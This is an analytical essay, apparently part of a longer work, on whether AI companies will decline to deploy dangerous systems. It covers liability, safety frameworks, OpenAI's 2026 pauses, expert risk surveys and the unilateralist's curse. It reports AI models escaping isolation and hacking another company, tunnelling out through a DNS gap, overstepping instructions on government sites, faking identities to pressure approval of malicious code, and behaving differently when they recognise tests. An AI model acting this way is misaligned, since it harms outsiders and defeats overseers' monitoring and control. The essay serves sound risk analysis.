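In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, agreed that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away and trusted experts to keep the machines safe. According to Fortune (2023), he said that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He compared the worry to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. In an interview with TIME, *Yann LeCun*, he said that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it first. In an online exchange reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, he wrote that the worst that can happen is that developers won't find a good way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them".

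The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the disaster scenarios are self-refuting. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he argues that they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. His advice about a malevolent "Doomsday Computer" is "Don't build one." In a reply to critics, *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), he says that nobody would ever build a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, because no complex technology pursues one goal regardless of everything else. He gives the example of his food processor, which has a safety guard.

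Some history also supports Pinker's argument that norms and institutions decide what societies do with a technology. He points out that rich democracies have long been able to put government cameras in every bar and bedroom, and haven't. But the example differs from AI because voters did not want the cameras, and customers do want capable AI.

Both men assume that testing comes first and that a failed test does little harm. But a test flight endangers the crew and anyone under the flight path, and a test of a capable AI system can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to make the test thorough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems. The accident happened during the kind of testing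 that Pinker expects any sensible developer to do.

LeCun's advice also comes too late for some systems, because a developer usually can't tell whether a system is dangerous until after building and running it. Airliners became safe by trial and error, as an editor's note in TIME points out, and many people died in the process.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's transcript pointed out that the real disagreement between the two sides is about how much warning there will be and how reliably a company such as Meta would stop. He also saw LeCun's position as useful, because anyone who says "we will see the danger and stop" should support measuring the danger and creating institutions able to stop.

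### Customers, courts and regulators

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more economic case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations adopt a tool only as fast as they learn to rely on it. They argue that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using, and that a system would have to perform reliably in less important work long before anyone put it in charge of something critical. They also want governments to strengthen these market incentives.

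Driverless cars fit this account well. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits within weeks. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Waymo, a rival with a better safety record, kept expanding.

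But the Cruise accident happened on a public street, to a person who could sue, and General Motors could easily afford the damages. Catastrophes differ on each of these points. They are also rare, so customers may have no bad experience to learn from. A system with a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of running for ten years without one, and during that time it would look very reliable.

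Liability also can't make a company lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $30 billion by deploying a system that has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose only its $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion and its expected profit is about $20 billion. For everyone combined, including the company, deployment has an expected net loss of about $70 billion. If the possible harm were ten times larger, the company's expected profit would be the same.

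Bengio argues that catastrophic risk is an externality, meaning that the harm falls mostly on people outside the company. Two of his examples are fossil fuels and thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Thalidomide was on sale in West Germany from 1957 to 1961. A company also wanted to sell it in the United States, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence, and few American children were harmed. The commercial motive was much the same in both countries, but in the United States an official could block the drug before it went on sale.

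Lawsuits mostly work after the event. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July incident, alleging inadequate safeguards. The suit shows that an AI company can face legal consequences for a limited accident. It can deter the next accident only if the company survives to learn from it and the courts still function. Liability gives executives no further reason to avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone, so in that case the argument from ruin rests on their own wish to live.

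### The bank failures of 2008

Banking has tested the idea that companies will protect themselves from ruin. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, had expected lenders to judge risks carefully because their own shareholders would bear the losses. In October 2008 he told a congressional committee that people who had relied on this self-interest, himself especially, were "in a state of shocked disbelief".

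Greenspan was right that bad lending would ruin the lenders. At the end of 2007, Lehman Brothers had about $31 of assets for every dollar of its shareholders' money, so a fall of just over 3 percent in the value of those assets would wipe out the shareholders. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, and ten days later Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history. But Greenspan was wrong to expect that the danger to the banks would restrain the people who ran them.

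Part of the explanation is that those people did not lose everything their banks lost. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Lehman and at Bear Stearns, another failed investment bank, had together received about $2.4 billion from bonuses and share sales since 2000.

Competition mattered as well. In July 2007, a few weeks after two Bear Stearns funds full of mortgage securities ran into trouble, the head of Citigroup, Charles Prince, told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company takeovers, and he also said that things would get complicated when the music stopped. A bank that left the market early would have lost business to its rivals for as long as the boom lasted.

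There is also good evidence that many bankers didn't see the crash coming. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong looked at how managers who dealt in mortgage securities had handled their own homes (*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, 2014). If these managers had known that prices were about to fall, they would probably have sold, or at least avoided buying. They did no better than lawyers or analysts in other parts of finance, and some bought second homes. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) that chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis. Banks whose chief executives had more of their wealth tied to shareholders' returns did no better than other banks, and perhaps worse.

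This last result weakens the case for trying to prevent a catastrophe by giving executives a bigger share of the loss. If they think the risk is tiny, a larger loss hardly changes their decision. The 2008 crisis shows that a company's interest in surviving is a weak safeguard, but because no banker expected to die, it provides much less evidence about what people do when they believe their own lives are at stake.

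### Small accidents as warnings

In *People will try to make ASI*, Bob expects small catastrophes to come first and make people coordinate. Expecting this is sensible for most technologies, and it doesn't require anyone to be far-sighted.

The summer of 2026 was the closest this argument has come to being tested. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article. An August article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a member of Congress, reports that Meta and Anthropic models had also been involved in security incidents. One Anthropic model had invented online identities to pressure people to approve malicious code. Lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

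OpenAI responded within weeks and spent a good deal of money, which counts in Bob's favour. It tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but the warning changed the pace of work at one company and didn't lead to a common pause.

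People also disagreed about what the warning meant. OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" level for the most dangerous capabilities, and some outsiders thought the July models had already reached it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if breaking out and attacking another company did not cross that line, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. A company that interprets its own threshold has room to decide that an alarming event did not cross it.

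Alice, the pessimist in the dialogue, thinks a warning can even speed up the race, much as Aschenbrenner expects of governments. She also describes the temptation to keep training a system until a detector stops showing danger, when the system may only have learned to fool the detector. OpenAI relies partly on reading its models' written reasoning, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). So the company knows about the problem Alice describes, but it hasn't necessarily solved it.

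A more fundamental problem is that people learn from a small accident only about the risk of similar accidents. OpenAI learned from the July incident to isolate its systems better, but nobody could learn from it how to recognise the kind of system Carlsmith worries about, which behaves well until it has more to gain by behaving badly.

### Use that no customer sees

Market pressure doesn't apply to internal use, which can give a company much of an advanced system's value. Customers can't punish failures they never hear about, and the company has no sales of the system to lose.

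OpenAI's description of its own process shows how much happens before a model reaches the market. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, models stay in isolated environments, though sometimes in enormous numbers. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on one famous mathematical problem. During internal deployment, employees use the model in their daily work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI itself calls this step a large change in the danger. Outside tests of the most capable models and a published account of test results come later, before public release.

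The law only partly covers this stage. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. Its risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally, but they apply to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

Internal use gives a company one strong reason to be careful, because a misbehaving model can damage the company's own systems first. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that employees' limited use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)). The company suspended access and wrote new tests, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to learn. However, the learning took place inside one company, and outsiders know about it because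 OpenAI chose to publish it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks that describe the capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will require. These frameworks are the closest thing to a written commitment not to deploy dangerous AI.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

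Under the same version, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports the company's assurance that it would not do this lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Anthropic had included a similar exception in its policy of October 2024, reasoning that if a rival was already endangering the world, Anthropic would add little to the risk.

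That reasoning applies to some dangers but not others. If a rival's model already gives instructions for a weapon to anyone who asks, a second model that does the same adds little danger. Loss of control is different, because each system adds a separate chance of it. If one company has released a system with a 5 percent chance of escaping human control, and a second company releases another with the same independent chance, the chance that at least one escapes nearly doubles, to 9.75 percent.

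Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each tightened and loosened their frameworks. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it extended the framework to some large-scale internal uses. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. About a week earlier it had narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by some insiders.

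Anthropic made its biggest policy change in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. The new version dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that stopping training while others went ahead would not help anyone. The company still said it would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

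These clauses state the strategy that suits a trust dilemma, which is to hold back if the others do. A company that sincerely preferred mutual restraint might write one, so they are not evidence of bad faith. But each company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, usually with little information about them. If each company suspects that the others are careless, all of them can relax their safeguards at once without breaking their commitments.

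OpenAI has since argued that companies need common rules for this reason. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed capability limits. Altman and Brockman say that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and they leave open where the first limit should be. OpenAI had already called on governments to shift the incentives in October 2026.

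### Models withheld or delayed

Companies have held models back many times. The hard part is finding a case in which they gave up something valuable for good.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that wrote passable English, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduates had already built their own copy. OpenAI had delayed the full release by nearly nine months over a danger that turned out to be small.

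Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. This is one of the more convincing cases of restraint by a single company, because Anthropic gave up what might have been an enormous commercial lead. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

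Google had been similarly cautious about its own chatbots until ChatGPT succeeded. It opened Bard to the public in March 2023. *Bloomberg* later reported that employees testing Bard had called it a liar and that one had begged the company not to launch it. The concern was bad advice and embarrassment, and nobody thought Bard could cause a catastrophe, but the case shows how quickly a rival can change what a careful company considers ready.

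Customers' preferences can work against safety. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed foolish plans. Some of its expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI gave their response more weight. The company began to withdraw the update three days later, after public complaints. Market pressure, which had first favoured the update, helped correct it because the fault was obvious and reversible.

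The clearest cases of lasting restraint involve narrow uses. In March 2024, OpenAI showed a tool that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. A year later, the company had still not released the tool widely. The potential for fraud was obvious, and OpenAI had much bigger products to sell.

Companies have more often limited who can use their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in important software. OpenAI offers its strongest capabilities for cyber defence and the life sciences only to users it has vetted, 日本時事新聞 reports. Limited access greatly reduces the chance that a criminal will use the model. It does less to prevent the model itself from misbehaving, because the model still runs inside the company and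 on its partners' systems.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence than most of these cases, because they affected its newest models and it says they were expensive.

OpenAI announced the first in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was responding to the July incident and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical level for hacking. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, with no start date. Other work continued or restarted piece by piece as it met the new security rules, with safety research given priority. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

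On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was the first of its models to reach the Critical level (*Path to Astra*). At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model after requiring stronger safeguards, and a later version is now one of the strongest models available to the public.

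The second pause began after another escape. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timeline, relayed by 日本時事新聞, the monitors quickly detected the behaviour, within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. That was longer than the procedure OpenAI had described in August would suggest, since staff were supposed to pause the work if they couldn't rule out a false alarm about a serious breach within 30 minutes.

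OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, dates the decision a few days later, to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. Perhaps the company stopped first and announced it afterwards. It said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

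OpenAI resumed after eleven days, having blocked the escape route in two independent places. It later added a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Its stated aspiration was full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. So OpenAI restarted after fixing a specific fault, before it could meet the standard of proof it thought ideal.

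### What each case can show

The table sorts the main cases. Restraint means that the company did not go ahead, and delay means that it went ahead later.

| Case | What happened | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Delay of nearly nine months | The model had little commercial value |
| Claude, 2022 | Delay until a rival had released its own chatbot | More testing also improved the product |
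| Bard, 2023 | Deployment despite a known concern | Google thought the possible harm was minor |
| Voice imitation, 2024 | Restraint from wide release for at least a year | Fraud was an obvious risk and the product was a small one |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Deployment despite a known concern, soon reversed | The trial results looked good |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Restraint from general release, with use by selected organisations | Anthropic could still use the model and earn money from it |
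| OpenAI's August pause, 2026 | Delay of two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Lawmakers and the press were watching |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Delay of eleven days | A known fault needed repair |
| Astra, 2026 | Deployment despite a known concern, with stronger safeguards | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |

Optimists can point out that OpenAI stopped its most valuable work twice in two months over incidents that had done limited damage, though no law required it to. If it will stop for a small danger, it should be more willing to stop for a large one. Sceptics can answer that it restarted within about two weeks both times, and that a company that intended to go ahead anyway would also pause to fix such problems, if only to protect itself from lawsuits and from its own models.

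A short pause followed by a restart is likely under both readings, so seeing one does little to show which is right. Suppose someone considers the two readings equally likely, and gives such a pause an 80 percent chance under the hopeful reading and a 70 percent chance under the sceptical one. Seeing the pause raises their confidence in the hopeful reading from 50 to about 53 percent. The pauses are evidence against the cruder view that competition makes any voluntary slowdown impossible.

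We would learn more from a longer stop, especially if a rival was catching up and the company had not found a fix. OpenAI's suspended training run could have become such a case, but in August the company described the delay as time to gather evidence before proceeding. Anthropic's decision to hold back a system in 2022 comes closer because the company gave up a real advantage, but that system was far too weak to cause a catastrophe.

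Of these cases, Astra comes closest to the level of danger at issue. OpenAI believed the model could do severe damage in the wrong hands and released it once it believed the safeguards were good enough. This shows how the company acts when it thinks it has reduced a serious risk to an acceptable level. We don't know that any company in these cases believed the risk remaining after its safeguards was catastrophic and had to choose between deploying the system and giving it up.

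## Deploying because the danger is underrated

OpenAI released Astra because it judged its safeguards sufficient, and it may have been right. But the second premise of the argument from ruin requires decision-makers to recognise a ruinous system before they deploy it. Honest judgements can be wrong, as they were when officials expected a short war in 1914. Even experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so a developer can find respectable support for almost any estimate.

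### How far the experts disagree

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked everyone about the long-run effects of AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, and also gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction.

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
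|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

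The third row has the highest median, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could destroy or disempower humanity and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from related research, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

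Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. Only 15 percent of those invited took part, but Grace and colleagues looked for signs that this had distorted the results and found no large effect. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. This may be because thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried think about it more.

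Forecasters' track records don't settle how dangerous AI is. In a 2022 tournament, the median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that it would do so by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. It did so in July 2025.

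More discussion hasn't settled the disagreement about the danger either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about that risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved much towards the other. They expected one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

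In newer surveys, estimates of the danger depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe and how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030.

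*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming estimates from 272 experts, who judged that, without new safety measures, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. But the survey's definition of catastrophic harm included a loss of $100 billion, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

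Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only about 3 percent of researchers named existential risk when asked to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. This is compatible with the survey by Grace and colleagues, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about fraud. But it suggests that researchers who would give an alarming number if asked may not be thinking about the risk at work.

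In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, differences this large are enough to reverse a government's choice. The model assumes a risk of 15 percent, based partly on the survey by Grace and colleagues.

### The most optimistic developer decides

When several developers can each deploy a dangerous system, the most optimistic one determines whether it is deployed. Disagreement about the danger therefore matters more than it would if the average opinion decided.

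Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many people could have done the same, and only one had to misjudge the risk for rabbits to spread across the country.

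In their model, N people each estimate the value of an act whose true value is V. Each estimate equals V plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If V is negative and p is the chance that one person wrongly thinks it positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The developers in the model all want what is best for everyone, and none is biased towards optimism. The problem comes from the number of developers who can act. If seven developers judge independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one deploys it is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52 percent.

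This figure depends heavily on the developers' errors being independent. Developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and use similar tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. They could also share their evidence and act on the average of their estimates. In the table, each developer still has a 10 percent chance of error, and errors are normally distributed, as they are in Bostrom and colleagues' examples. "Half shared" means half the variance of each error comes from a source common to all the developers.

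| Developers | Errors | How they decide | Chance that at least one deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Independent | Separately | 52% |
| 3 | Independent | Separately | 27% |
| 7 | Half shared | Separately | 35% |
| 7 | Fully shared | Separately | 10% |
| 7 | Independent | On the average estimate | 0.03% |
| 7 | Half shared | On the average estimate | 4.5% |

Shared errors make it less likely that anyone deploys, but when the mistake does happen, several developers are likely to make it together, and none of them will be able to warn the others. Shared errors also remove most of the benefit of sharing evidence. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between developers, so the last figure is over a hundred times the one above it.

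AI itself may become a source of shared error. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered one of the questions used by Grace and colleagues. Human researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models' estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, and more reasoning hardly changed them. If companies ask such models to assess their risks, seven seemingly separate opinions may be worth little more than one.

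Sharing evidence can also fail for ordinary reasons. Developers guard their methods from one another, and some findings are dangerous to publish. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often still disagree after a full briefing, as the 22 forecasters did.

A developer can correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what it would mean to be the only one who thought the system safe. In one version of the model, the best rule for four developers is for each to deploy only if its own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. For the system in the table, this would cut the chance that any of the four deploys from 34 percent to about 4 percent. But all four have to follow the rule, and each will sometimes hold back a safe system.

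*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without general consent has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. But past cases are a poor guide to acts that could end humanity. Humanity survived every past unilateral act, so the record can't include a loss of that kind, and good results on average are little comfort if a single failure can't be reversed.

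### Who ends up in charge

The calculation gives every developer the same chance of error, as if developers were a random sample of people. But people who think a technology is too dangerous are less likely to spend their careers building it. When Bostrom and colleagues discuss who should vote on a risky act, they note that some people lack the means to carry it out only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea.

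Suppose people qualified to run an AI company fall into five equal groups, which put the risk at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, and their average of about 15 percent is correct. If everyone above 10 percent chooses other work, the average among those who remain is about 5 percent. The industry now underrates the danger by a factor of about three, even though nobody has reasoned badly or changed their mind.

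Some people do leave over safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But he soon joined Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI. Worry can also draw people into the industry, because some of the most worried want to be there when the decisions are made. The heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so selection hasn't removed everyone who takes the danger seriously. It is probably more likely to remove people who think nobody should build such systems.

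Those who stay then have reasons to revise their estimates downwards. The economist Linda Babcock and colleagues showed how easily this happens in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the same file on a real lawsuit, and asked them to predict what a judge would award and to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. When people knew their roles before reading the file, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only afterwards, 6 percent failed. Knowing their side changed how people read the evidence, even though they had only a few dollars at stake and earned a bonus for an accurate prediction. An AI executive may have billions at stake, and has usually chosen a side years before the evidence on a new model arrives.

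Much of the harm from a mistake would also fall on other people. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought that users and the public were most vulnerable to the risks, but that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI bore most of the responsibility for dealing with them.

### Warnings that do not reach the top

People in an organisation can also know about a danger without those in charge knowing. When the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, rubber seals in its booster rockets failed and seven astronauts died. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in such cold weather because the seals might fail. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. A presidential commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch never learned of the engineers' opposition.

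The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said about 1 in 100,000. By the end of the program, two of 135 flights had ended in the loss of a shuttle, a rate of about 1 in 68. The managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than a thousand, even though they had access to everything the engineers knew.

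AI companies have had similar gaps. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The board had the power to stop a dangerous release, though it had no need to fear ChatGPT. OpenAI also had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped this practice in 2024, after it became public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees who report catastrophic risks.

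These measures help when somebody inside has noticed the danger. They do nothing when the company's tests have failed to reveal it.

### What safety tests can miss

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Tests measure only models that already exist, so evaluators have to assess the next one by extrapolating from earlier models, which works only while progress is fairly smooth.

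Tests of existing models have limits too. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often inaccurate. Even if a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious failure, evaluators can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. At that rate, it could still fail 3,000 times in 10 million tasks. This bound also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests.

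Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that the best model studied scored 0.83 at this task, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. People scored 0.92.

Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some cases. The same month, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that training had cut the rate at which o3 secretly broke rules in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, which may explain part of the improvement.

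By February 2026 the problem was serious enough to prevent one assessment. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research examined an early version of the model and found no glaring misbehaviour. But Apollo saw so many signs of the model recognising the tests that it thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without much more work.

Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20 percent. A safe model always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes only 20 percent of the time. After a pass, the developer should lower the estimate to about 5 percent. But if a dangerous model recognises the test 80 percent of the time, and always passes when it does, the estimate should fall only to about 17 percent. A developer who doesn't know that the model can recognise the test will honestly report a risk less than a third as large as the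 evidence supports.

When a model recognises a test, the developer loses much of the ability to tell whether the model is safe or hiding something. The recognition itself doesn't mean that the model is hiding anything, because a safe model may recognise tests just as often.

### When a low estimate may be right

People can revise their judgement of the danger as new evidence arrives. Researchers found that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested, published the finding and began to work around the problem. Some of the forecasters surveyed in 2026 expected warning events to bring protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts thought that such an event, if it happened,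 was as likely as not to come by 2035. They also saw a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Governments can already act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was not quite what the forecasters had in mind, because the government used an export-control directive and acted after the models' release. But it shows that a government can overrule a company's own estimate of the danger.

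Outside evaluators, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR, can correct a company's optimism because they don't profit from a release. If each of the seven developers needed an evaluator's approval, and evaluators missed only one in ten of the dangerous systems that developers had missed, each developer's chance of deploying a dangerous system would fall from 10 to 1 percent. The chance that at least one developer does so would fall from 52 to about 7 percent. If evaluators relied on the same tests as developers and missed half of these systems, that chance would fall only to about 30 percent. Both estimates assume that evaluators can block a release. In practice, they mostly advise, and they often depend on the company for access.

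Finally, people who deploy a system that others fear may be right that the danger is small, so deployment is not in itself evidence that they underrate it. The superforecasters' record so far supports their estimate of 0.38 percent as well as the experts' record supports their estimate of 3 percent. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones.

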